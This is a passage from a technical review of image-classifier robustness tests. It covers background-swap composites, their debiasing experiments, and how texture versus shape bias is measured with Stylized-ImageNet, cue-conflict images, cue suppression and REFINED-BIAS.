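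The separate searches also give each classifier different test images. If one classifier scores 20% and another 30%, the difference may come from the images, for example because one search found backgrounds with part of an insect still in them. Testing every classifier on the backgrounds that fooled one of them would give them all the same images, but it would be unfair to that classifier, because the tester chose those images for its mistakes. ImageNet-D, a set of generated images, addresses this by selecting images that several stand-in classifiers got wrong and testing other classifiers on them.

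### One hard pairing for every classifier

Li applied the same separation to whole labels instead of single images. A *pairing* gives each object label a background label that no other object shares, such as sea for every truck and grass for every cat. Li looked for the pairing on which one group of classifiers was least accurate, then tested whether it was also hard for other classifiers and on new photographs.

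The photographs come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection whose annotators outlined the objects and labelled background materials such as grass and sky. Li used eight object labels (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight background labels (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds), with 100 images of each. Every background is a square crop that contains no annotated object and is at least 90% one material. Every object appears at the same size in the centre of the image. Each of the 64 combinations of object and background has 100 composites, or 6,400 in total.

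Li sorted 40 classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies between 63.1% and 88.9%, by accuracy and grouped neighbours into pairs. A coin flip decided which classifier in each pair went into which half of the set. Li used one half to choose which background each object gets and tested the other half on those combinations. A classifier's answer is the object label, out of eight, whose ImageNet classes have the highest total probability.

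For each combination of object and background, Li measured how much the background changed the selecting half's average accuracy, compared with the same objects on plain grey. Accuracy on airplanes fell by 51.3 percentage points on buildings but only 5.5 on sky. A pairing gives each of the eight objects a different background, and its score is the sum of the eight accuracy changes. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 pairings, few enough to score them all. The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest score, and Li compared it with 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds.

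On the photographs used for the search, the hardest pairing lowered the tested half's average accuracy by 7.4 points. This figure is hard to interpret because the lowest of 40,320 scores is probably low partly by luck, and that luck comes from photographs that both halves share. After allowing for the search, Li could be confident only that the drop was at least 1.3 points, which is below the 3-point minimum set in advance for a drop to count.

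The better evidence comes from 1,600 photographs that were not used to choose the pairings. On these, average accuracy fell from 50.3% over the random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest, a drop of 6.6 points. When Li repeatedly resampled the photographs, the drop exceeded 4.2 points 95% of the time. On another 1,600 photographs, the drop was 7.1 points.

The result doesn't depend much on how the coin flips divided the classifiers, since the drop on the new photographs stayed between 5.8 and 7.6 points over 200 different divisions. It also doesn't depend on finding the hardest pairing. Li tested the one of the 200 random pairings that was hardest for the selecting half of the classifiers. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points relative to the average over all 64 combinations, compared with 6.5 for the hardest pairing, and the uncertainty in the difference between these two drops includes zero.

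Backgrounds chosen image by image carried over less well to new photographs. Li matched each object with a background crop to make the selecting half of the classifiers as inaccurate as possible. This lowered the tested classifiers' accuracy by 11.8 points on the original photographs but by only 2.8 on the new ones. Some weakening of the effect was inevitable, because Li transferred the matches by position in the list. If the 17th car had gone with the 40th snow crop, the new 17th car went with the new 40th snow crop, though the new images shared only their labels with the old ones. Still, the weaker effect suggests that the results of searches like the one for adversarial insect backgrounds may generalize poorly to other photographs.

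### Pasting an object back where it came from

The averages on the new photographs cover only 14 of the 20 tested classifiers because the others failed Li's compositing check. Li pasted each of the 800 objects back onto its own surroundings and compared each classifier's predictions on these composites with its predictions on the untouched originals. A classifier failed if its number of correct predictions changed by more than eight, or 1% of the objects.

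Pasting can make classification easier. Of the six classifiers that failed, four got more answers right after pasting and two got fewer. PoolFormer-S24, for example, corrected 26 wrong answers but got 9 wrong that it had previously got right. One possible reason is that the surroundings are resized one extra time, which may soften them slightly and make the object stand out.

The check measures only the net change in the number of right answers, so CAFormer-S36 passed with a change of zero even though nine of its right answers had become wrong and nine of its wrong answers had become right.

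The check also can't detect a bad cut-out, because Li pasted the object onto surroundings that still contained it. A leg that the outline missed would still be visible there, but would disappear on a foreign background. The hardest pairing and the random ones contain the same cut-outs, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of this problem, as it does in the BG-gap. Li also tested trimming the outlines by one pixel and, separately, blurring them, and the drop hardly changed.

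Leaving out the six classifiers made little difference to the main result. With all 20 included, the drop is 6.9 points.

Adding this check to ImageNet-9 would help separate the effects of pasting from those of the new background. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on untouched photographs, 88% with objects pasted back where they came from, 80% on Mixed-Same and 60% on Mixed-Rand. Blending and resizing would account for the first 2 points lost. The next 8 would come from switching to another background of the same class, together with any faults in the cut-outs that the new background exposes. The 20-point drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand is the BG-gap.

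### Which combinations cause the drop

Li's average weights every object label equally, so the 6.6 points can be broken down by label. The table gives each label's loss on the new photographs and the share of COCO's training photographs of that object that also show the background.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Photographs of the object that show this background | Points lost against random pairings |
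|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 37% | 22.9 |
| Truck | Sea | 2% | 13.9 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 19% | 6.9 |
| Cat | Grass | 5% | 6.4 |
| Horse | Snow | 3% | 2.6 |
| Dog | Sky | 18% | 1.3 |
| Train | Tree | 60% | 0.2 |
| Car | Clouds | 16% | −1.8 |

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on sea account for 4.6 of the 6.6 points. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest pairing of the remaining labels lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of only 0.6. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few combinations are hard for many classifiers, but it only weakly supports the general claim that pairings hard for one classifier are also hard for others.

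Cars are assigned clouds, although classifiers are slightly more accurate on cars there than on their random backgrounds. The half used to choose backgrounds lost more accuracy on cars against concrete walls, but each background can go to only one object, and total accuracy is lowest when buses get the walls.

Rarity alone doesn't explain which combinations are hard. Airplanes are hard to classify with buildings even though the two often appear together in COCO, while horses seldom appear with snow but are little affected by it. The scoring may explain some of the differences. The dog label covers 118 ImageNet classes, whereas airplane, horse and train cover one each. If an uncertain classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the classes involved, about 80% of it goes to "dog", which becomes the predicted label. This may be part of the reason dogs seem unaffected by their background.

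#### The order of the classifiers

All the tested classifiers lost accuracy on the hardest pairing, and those with low ImageNet accuracy generally lost the most. On the new photographs, losses ranged from 1.8 points for FocalNet-B to 11.5 points for VGG-16 (2014).

Li also checked whether the hardest pairing changes which of two classifiers looks better. Among the 14 classifiers that passed the compositing check, 79 pairs had one classifier reliably ahead over all 64 combinations. A reversal counted only if the leader fell behind on the hardest pairing by more than 2 points, even at the favourable end of the uncertainty interval. None of the 79 pairs met this criterion.

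This test could detect only large reversals. ReXNet-R led FocalNet-B by 2.1 points over all combinations and trailed it by 3.8 on the hardest pairing, but the interval for that deficit ran from 0.1 to 7.4 points, so the result did not count as a reversal. With intervals this wide, a classifier would have to fall almost 6 points behind to meet the criterion. A tester who needs to distinguish two similar classifiers would want more than the 800 composites in Li's hardest pairing.

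### Making the object smaller and moving it

Li kept every object in the centre and at one size. ImageNet photographs also tend to show the object large and near the centre, and a classifier that copes with a new background under those conditions may still fail when the object is small and off to one side. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier test set that systematically varies the size, location and rotation of pasted objects. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) combined changes of size and position with changes of background in a set called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The figures below come from the first version of *Corner Cases*, released in May 2025, and may differ from those in the version later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

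The test set covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fatima and colleagues copied the contents of each object's bounding box, then removed the object from the photograph and filled the hole with a learned inpainting model. They pasted the copy onto either its own filled-in background or one from another class, in either the centre or the top right corner. The copy covered 6%, 14% or 25% of the image, all smaller than the typical object in ImageNet. The two kinds of background, two positions and three sizes make 12 groups, each with 50 test images per class.

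Fatima and colleagues call the foreign backgrounds random, but their description suggests that each object class gets a single randomly chosen background class. If so, the test is closer to Mixed-Next than to Mixed-Rand, and its difficulty depends partly on which pairings they drew.

The paper reports the accuracy of five pretrained networks on every group. The table shows their ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on five of the groups. The object is in the centre of the image in the columns between "Ordinary" and the last.

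| Network | Ordinary | 25%, own background | 25%, foreign background | 6%, own background | 6%, foreign background | 6%, foreign background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 45.8% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 45.5% | 40.8% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Hiera | 84.5% | 74.1% | 47.3% | 49.5% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
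| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 41.4% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

Every network does worst on the group in the last column, where size matters more than position. For ConvNeXt-Base, shrinking a centred object on a foreign background from 25% of the image to 6% lowers accuracy by 47 points, and moving it to the corner lowers it by another 5. Small objects are harder to recognise on any background because they contain fewer pixels, and the same shrinkage on the object's own background lowers accuracy by 20 points. The foreign background therefore lowers accuracy by 12 points for large objects and 39 for small ones.

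These differences are not BG-gaps. The object's own background is probably a stronger cue than the background of another photograph of the same class, which is what Mixed-Same uses.

ResNet-50 has the lowest ordinary accuracy of the five networks but the second-highest accuracy in the worst group. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to performance on small, displaced objects, at least among these networks. ConvNeXt-Base is best throughout, which Fatima and colleagues attribute to its data augmentation, the random changes made to its training images. It was also the only one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the extra data may be the reason instead.

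Another of their comparisons gives some reason to doubt that augmentation is enough. A ResNet-50 trained with several kinds of augmentation had higher ordinary accuracy than a plain one (80.3% against 76.1%), but was less accurate on objects in the corner of a foreign background at all three sizes. For the largest objects, its accuracy was 36.4%, against 46.6% for the plain model.

The way the images are constructed leaves some doubt about how much of the loss comes from the background. Fatima and colleagues paste the whole rectangle, which includes a strip of the original scene that may help the classifier and sharp edges that may hurt it. They also tried cutting along the object's outline, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on large, centred objects from 72.4% to 55.2% even on their own backgrounds. They attribute this drop to inaccurate outlines of small and thin objects such as insects,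 but removing the original scene from around the object could also have contributed.

#### A version with strongly suggestive backgrounds

In a second version, Fatima and colleagues removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and chose backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base could still recognise without them, such as "snorkel", "bobsled" and "volleyball". They pasted objects from ten other classes, nine of them dog breeds, onto these backgrounds. When the objects were smallest and placed in a corner, ConvNeXt-Base scored 1.0% and the other four networks scored 0.0%.

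Comparing ConvNeXt-Base with the other classifiers may be unfair because it was used to help choose the backgrounds. For large objects in the corner, it leads ResNet-50 by 5 points in the main set but trails it by 12 in this version, although it stays ahead when the object is in the centre. Li avoids this problem by using some classifiers to select the backgrounds and testing different ones.

### Debiasing methods on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet

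Fatima and colleagues also tested whether training could repair the failures. They made 400 training images per class, of which 320 show objects at the two larger sizes on their own backgrounds. Only 80 come from the eight more difficult groups, to imitate the rarity of such pictures in ImageNet. Starting from a pretrained ResNet-50, they compared ordinary fine-tuning on these images with two debiasing methods:

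- *Just Train Twice* trains a network, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains again with many more copies of those images. Here each one counted 50 times.
- *Deep Feature Reweighting* keeps everything the network has learned except its last layer, then retrains that layer on equal numbers of images from every group.

The results are reported in three categories. "Easy" contains the two larger sizes on their own backgrounds, and "hard" contains the two smaller sizes on foreign ones. "Medium" contains the smallest objects on their own backgrounds and the largest on foreign ones.

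| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ImageNet | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy on the hard groups by 41 points. Deep Feature Reweighting added 2.2 points on the hard groups but lost 2.4 on the easy ones. Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in every category. With a different network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, Deep Feature Reweighting reached 61.7% on the hard groups, below the 63.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. Fatima and colleagues took the settings for Deep Feature Reweighting from earlier work on ImageNet-9, so careful tuning might improve its results.

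Training on more of the difficult images helped. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all 12 groups raised its score on the smallest objects in the corner of a foreign background from 6.8% to 54.5%. But the training and test images place the objects in the same corner, so the gain may not extend to other positions. If both sets also pair classes with backgrounds in the same way, the network could have learned the pairing as a new cue, as the network trained on Mixed-Next apparently did.

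Some of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning on composites comes from adapting to pasted images. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny only on the easy groups, where every object keeps its own background, its accuracy on the hard groups still rose from 29.2% to 51.4%. That is about two thirds of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, even though the background remained a useful cue in the training images. Higher accuracy on composites after training on composites therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifier relies less on backgrounds. A fair comparison needs a second network trained on composites with unchanged backgrounds.

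## Building a texture test

To replace an object's texture without changing its shape, testers usually repaint the photograph with style transfer, which gives one image the surface patterns of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to make the two best-known texture tests. Stylized-ImageNet is a repainted copy of all of ImageNet. The much smaller cue-conflict set has 1,280 images that each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Researchers still use both kinds of image. For example, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests for texture bias with cue-conflict images and a repainted version of a smaller ImageNet.

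### How style transfer works

Style transfer relies on a convolutional neural network (CNN), the same kind of classifier as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Each layer of a CNN contains many small detectors for patterns such as an edge, a patch of orange or a few stripes. A detector outputs a number for every position in the image, and the number is high where its pattern occurs.

These numbers, kept in their positions, record what is where, and style transfer treats them as the image's *content*. For the *style*, it ignores position and records only which patterns occur together. If F_ip is the response of detector i at position p, the entry for detectors i and j is

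G_ij = Σ_p F_ip × F_jp

The table of these entries for all pairs of detectors is a Gram matrix. Suppose an image has only four positions. A stripe detector and an orange detector both respond with 1 at the first two positions and 0 at the others, so their entry is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. Moving the orange stripes to the last two positions leaves the entry at 2, but separating the stripes from the orange lowers it to 0. The matrix therefore distinguishes a tiger's coat from a zebra beside an orange wall, but contains no information about where the coat is.

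A program gives a cat the texture of elephant skin by adjusting the pixels of an image step by step until its content resembles that of a cat photograph and its Gram matrices resemble those of the elephant skin.

### Stylized-ImageNet

To make Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet training and validation photograph once, each in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. They used a fast method, AdaIN, because adjusting pixels step by step would have taken too long for over a million photographs. They made the cue-conflict images with the slower step-by-step method, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet can't do well on them just by learning the marks that AdaIN leaves.

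The painting is chosen at random, so its brushwork is unrelated to the class. But repainting also changes the colours and affects the background as well as the object, so a fall in accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet can't be attributed to the object's texture alone.

To check that the repainting removes texture cues, Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small squares of the image (9, 17 or 33 pixels wide) and can't learn how distant parts fit together. The table shows top-5 accuracy.

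| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

BagNet-9 reaches 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so 9-by-9-pixel squares contain a good deal of information about the class. Even after training on repainted images, it reaches only 10.0% on them, so the repainting evidently removes most of that information. ResNet-50, which can use larger structures, still reaches 79.0% on the repainted images.

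Geirhos and colleagues describe the 82.6% in the top row as a sign that features learned from repainted images work well on photographs. However, they started the training on repainted images from a network already trained on ImageNet, because that gave better results. Some of the network's accuracy on photographs may come from that earlier training.

The 16.4% is also hard to interpret because the repainted images look unlike anything in the training set. Some of the loss may come from this, just as some of the loss on composites comes from pasting.

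### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

The cue-conflict set has 16 broad classes, such as cat, elephant, bottle, clock and airplane. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten per class, and 48 texture images, three per class. Most texture images of animals show skin or fur close up. A bottle has no characteristic surface, so its texture images show many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only source images that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, since a network can't classify an image by a texture it doesn't recognise.

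Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of shape class and texture class, for a total of 1,280. In 16 × 5 = 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same class, so they don't conflict. The researchers left these 80 out of the analysis, leaving 1,200. A tester could use the 80 as a control similar to Mixed-Same, because they were repainted in the same way but both cues still indicate the right answer.

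These images are easy to miscount. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ten of the 16 classes and removed 230 images, which they describe as having the same class for shape and texture. Only 80 images fit that description. The other 150 must be the ones that combine two of the six classes the networks hadn't learned, so neither the shape nor the texture answer was available.

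A classifier's *shape bias* is the number of times it answers with the shape class, divided by the number of times it answers with either the shape class or the texture class:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Suppose a network gives the shape class for 180 of the 1,200 images, the texture class for 620 and some other class for 400. Its shape bias is 180 / 800 = 22.5%, since the 400 other answers don't count.

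Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with ten people. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

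The networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The last row is still important because it shows that ResNet-50 mostly follows shape when trained on other images, which means a preference for texture isn't built into its design.

Shape bias has since become a common way to judge training methods. Sauer and Geiger, for instance, used it to evaluate their CGN-trained classifiers. But the score can vary between tests of nominally the same network. Geirhos and colleagues measured 22% for ResNet-50 and 43% for AlexNet. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also measured 22% for ResNet-50, but only 26% for AlexNet. The two groups may have used differently trained copies of AlexNet.

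### Objections to the cue-conflict test

#### The images

A texture image made up of many bottles also shows the shape of a bottle, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the small bottles by their shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their textures can include small-scale shapes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that style transfer also carries over colour and pieces of contour.

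Kim and colleagues looked for this leak by comparing networks' accuracy class by class. If the content of a cue-conflict image represents shape, networks should recognise the same classes from it as from outline drawings and silhouettes. Accuracy on the content correlated with accuracy on outline drawings, but not with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the style, which is supposed to contain only texture, also correlated somewhat with accuracy on shape images.

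Texture also fills more of the picture than shape does. The original objects had white backgrounds, but style transfer covers those too, so an airplane with the texture of clocks is surrounded by clocks. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture answers, because CNNs add up local evidence from the whole image.

An experiment in the original paper supports them. Geirhos and colleagues also cut texture images to the outline of an object and left the rest white, and the CNNs' bias towards texture was less pronounced on these images. Cutting along the outline removes the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes, which should have made shape harder to use. The texture bias weakened anyway, which suggests that the repainted backgrounds had contributed to it. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret than the others because they separate shape and texture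 less clearly.

#### The comparison with people

Burgert and colleagues point out that the icons on the answer buttons were silhouettes, which may have prompted people to match shapes. Their own study used words instead of icons, but it also used different images and a different task. None of these studies repeated the cue-conflict experiment with words, so the size of the icons' effect is unknown.

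People may also have chosen the shape because they couldn't tell what the texture was. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both classes in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Geirhos and colleagues had told another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, and those people still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape, but unrecognisable textures would produce the same result.

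#### The ratio

Kim and colleagues object that shape bias doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gives the shape class for 8% of images and the texture class for 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that gives the shape class for 80% and the texture class for 20% has the same shape bias, though it recognises the shape in ten times as many images.

Results from Anilkumar Girija and colleagues show how this can affect a comparison. They trained ResNet-50 with a penalty for keeping information about artificial surface changes, such as blur and speckle, and then combined the penalty with a new way of matching image parts to stored examples. The table covers the 450 conflict images whose two classes were both among the ten the networks had learned. The last two columns are calculated from the other two.

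| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 55.1% | 25.8% | 26% |
| ResNet-50 with the penalty | 19.1% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 28% |
| Penalty and matching combined | 29.8% | 29.7% | 40.5% | 50% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on all of ImageNet | 33.8% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 46% |

The penalty alone raises the shape bias from 25.7% to 28.4% by turning some texture answers into other errors, without adding any shape answers. The combined method increases shape answers by 11 points, but more than half of its rise in shape bias comes from a 25-point fall in texture answers. It also has a higher shape bias than ViT-B/16, a transformer network, although ViT-B/16 recognises more shapes. Papers that report a shape bias should therefore also report the separate shares of shape, texture and other answers.

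#### The list of allowed answers

ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test accepts only the 16 broad ones. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat" because rabbit isn't one of the 16. Kim and colleagues argue that this credits networks with answers they wouldn't have given.

On average, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested gave the shape class for 4% of images with all labels allowed and 20% with the restricted list, so most of the shape answers appeared only when the other labels were removed. The share of images for which they gave the texture class rose from 21% to 30%.

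The restriction can also raise or lower a model's shape bias. It raises ResNet-50's from 19% to 22% but lowers Inception v3's from 56% to 50%. It lowers the shape bias of one ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to the pixels of its input images from 90% to 74%.

The people in the original experiment had only 16 labels to choose from, so a comparison between people and networks has to limit the networks to the same 16. A comparison among networks can use the full set of labels, which is closer to how the networks are used.

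### Suppressing one cue at a time

A classifier can favor one cue over another and still classify images correctly without the favored cue. Suppose a classifier gives three points to the class that the texture indicates and two to the class that the shape indicates, then chooses the class with the most points. On cue-conflict images it always chooses the texture's class, so its shape bias is 0%. But removing the texture from ordinary photographs doesn't lower its accuracy, because the right class still gets two points from the shape.

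Burgert and colleagues therefore avoid conflicts. They weaken one cue in a photograph and measure how much of the classifier's accuracy remains. In their main experiment they used four changes:

- For global shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of 3 × 3 squares and shuffled them.
- For local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear, they shuffled a finer grid of 6 × 6. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so each square is about 37 pixels wide.
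- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

The test contains 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 broad classes. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour weakened |
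|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training loses far more accuracy when squares of the image are shuffled than when texture is smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mostly on local shape. With modern training, which runs longer and alters the training images in more varied ways, the same architecture retains more than twice as much accuracy when local shape is weakened. CLIP ViT, which learned from pairs of images and captions, comes closest to human performance.

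#### How well the changes isolate a cue

Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each change preserves. Their texture score compares the amount of fine detail before and after the change, and their shape score compares the edges. A score of 1 means no measured loss.

| Change | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
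| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, whereas shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Because shuffling is the more severe treatment, the gap between 80% and 28% doesn't show how ResNet-50 would respond if both cues were equally weak. Stronger blurring doesn't solve this problem, because box blur removes most of the shape along with most of the texture.

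Shuffling has a texture score of 1.00, but it also adds edges between the squares. The score doesn't reflect this added fine detail because it can't rise above 1. To see whether these edges cause errors, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones. With a 4 × 4 grid, ResNet-50 with basic training kept 81% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 55% with shuffling. With an 8 × 8 grid, it kept 54% with the lines and 7% with shuffling. The lines alone therefore produce between two fifths and half of the loss, though they also interrupt some of the object's own contours. As Burgert and colleagues say, the lines don't explain the whole effect, but 28% overstates how much of it comes from losing local shape.

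#### How the photographs were chosen

Burgert and colleagues mostly chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. These probably contain several clear cues, so a network can lose one and still be right. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, without this selection, ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was weakened. The selection may not explain the whole difference between 62% and 80%, because telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder than telling 16 apart. Either way, the network lost a considerable 38% of its accuracy when about half of the texture was removed.

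In 88% of the 1,000 classes, weakening local shape reduced accuracy more than weakening texture did. Accuracy on zebras, corn and spiders' webs, among other classes, depended unusually little on local shape.

The rule for counting answers also affects the results. In the main experiment, a network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right class a probability above one half. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the most probable class as the answer, accuracy on images with weakened local shape rose from 28% to 36% for ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN. People scored 76%, so the change reduced ConvNeXtV2's gap with people from 11 percentage points to 1.

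The test can detect reliance on texture. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost a lot of accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture. For ImageNet, the results are good evidence that ResNet-50 doesn't classify by fine texture alone, because shuffling leaves most of that texture in place and accuracy still falls sharply. They are weaker evidence that it makes little use of texture, and they are compatible with the original finding that ResNet-50 usually classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict.

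### REFINED-BIAS: shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues built a dataset, REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one cue, either shape or texture. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass and the iPod, and supply only shape images. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry, the cheetah and brain coral, and supply only texture images.

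Kim and colleagues make a shape image by separating the object from its background, blurring its surface and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They make a texture image by cutting patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranging them. They then inspect the results by hand, though skipping this step hardly changed their main findings.

Each image's score is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the right class among all its labels. If a network ranks the right class first, second and hundredth on three images, its average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Kim and colleagues compute separate averages for shape images and texture images, so an improvement on one can't offset a decline on the other.

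People recognised the new images more reliably than the old ones. Agreement in the table is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| | REFINED-BIAS, shape | REFINED-BIAS, texture | Cue-conflict, shape | Cue-conflict, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 99% | 87% | 78% | 42% |
| Agreement among people | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
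| CNNs' average accuracy, all labels allowed | 46% | 63% | 4% | 21% |

The figures for CNNs aren't quite comparable, because a network can have high accuracy for both shape and texture on REFINED-BIAS but not on cue-conflict images, where the two classes compete and only one can be ranked first. Some of the rise from 4% to 46% therefore comes from removing this competition and choosing easier classes, and the rest from drawing the cues more clearly.

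#### Scores for different networks

| Network | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 |

BagNet-9 is a useful check on the test because it can use only squares 9 pixels wide and so shouldn't recognise shapes. Its shape score is close to zero, as expected. The last three networks are transformers and were trained with more varied image alterations than the CNNs, so Kim and colleagues advise against comparing the two families.

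The ResNet-50 trained to resist changes to an image's pixels scored 74% on shape bias in the older test. Its separate shape and texture scores are 0.43 and 0.50, both lower than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its high shape bias therefore doesn't mean it became better at recognising shapes.

#### The effect of choosing one-cue classes

Choosing classes with one dominant cue makes the images easy to recognise, but the shape and texture scores are then hard to compare. The shape score comes from hourglasses and iPods, and the texture score from strawberries and cheetahs. ResNet-50's nearly equal scores don't show that it gives the two cues equal weight, because one group of classes may be easier than the other. Comparing two networks on the same cue is safer, since both are tested on the same images.

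The scores also measure how well a network can use a cue where that cue is most useful. A network might recognise a cheetah from its spots alone and still rely on shape for most animals. REFINED-BIAS doesn't measure how much a network uses texture across all of ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues show how much the choice of classes matters. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with networks whose training they expected to strengthen reliance on shape, for example by including repainted images. All four groups of these networks showed a statistically significant shift towards shape on the 20 chosen classes, but none did on classes without a dominant cue. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to test only on distinctive classes. But shape and surface probably both help identify many ordinary classes, and the expected shift remains unconfirmed for those.

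They judge other tests by the same expectation. They rate the test by Burgert and colleagues as less reliable partly because it does not show the shift. That reasoning assumes that the training changed how the networks use shape, which is what such a test should establish.

### Which test to use

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable test | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue the classifier follows when shape and texture disagree | Cue-conflict images | Shape, texture and other answers separately, and the labels allowed |
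| How much accuracy depends on fine texture in ordinary photographs | Suppression, on photographs not selected for confidence | Results at several strengths, and how much shape each one removes |
| Whether the classifier can recognise a shape or a surface by itself | REFINED-BIAS | The two scores, without combining them |
| How accurate it is when texture carries no information about any of the 1,000 classes | Stylized-ImageNet validation images | Accuracy on the originals, and whether training included repainted images |

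### Whether shape bias predicts accuracy under other shifts

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that classifiers that rely on shape do better on damaged images, because noise or snow changes an object's surface more than its outline. Their own results only partly support this. They trained ResNet-50 in four ways and tested each version on the damaged images of ImageNet-C. The table also includes the shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured for the last two versions.

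| Training images | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Error score on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
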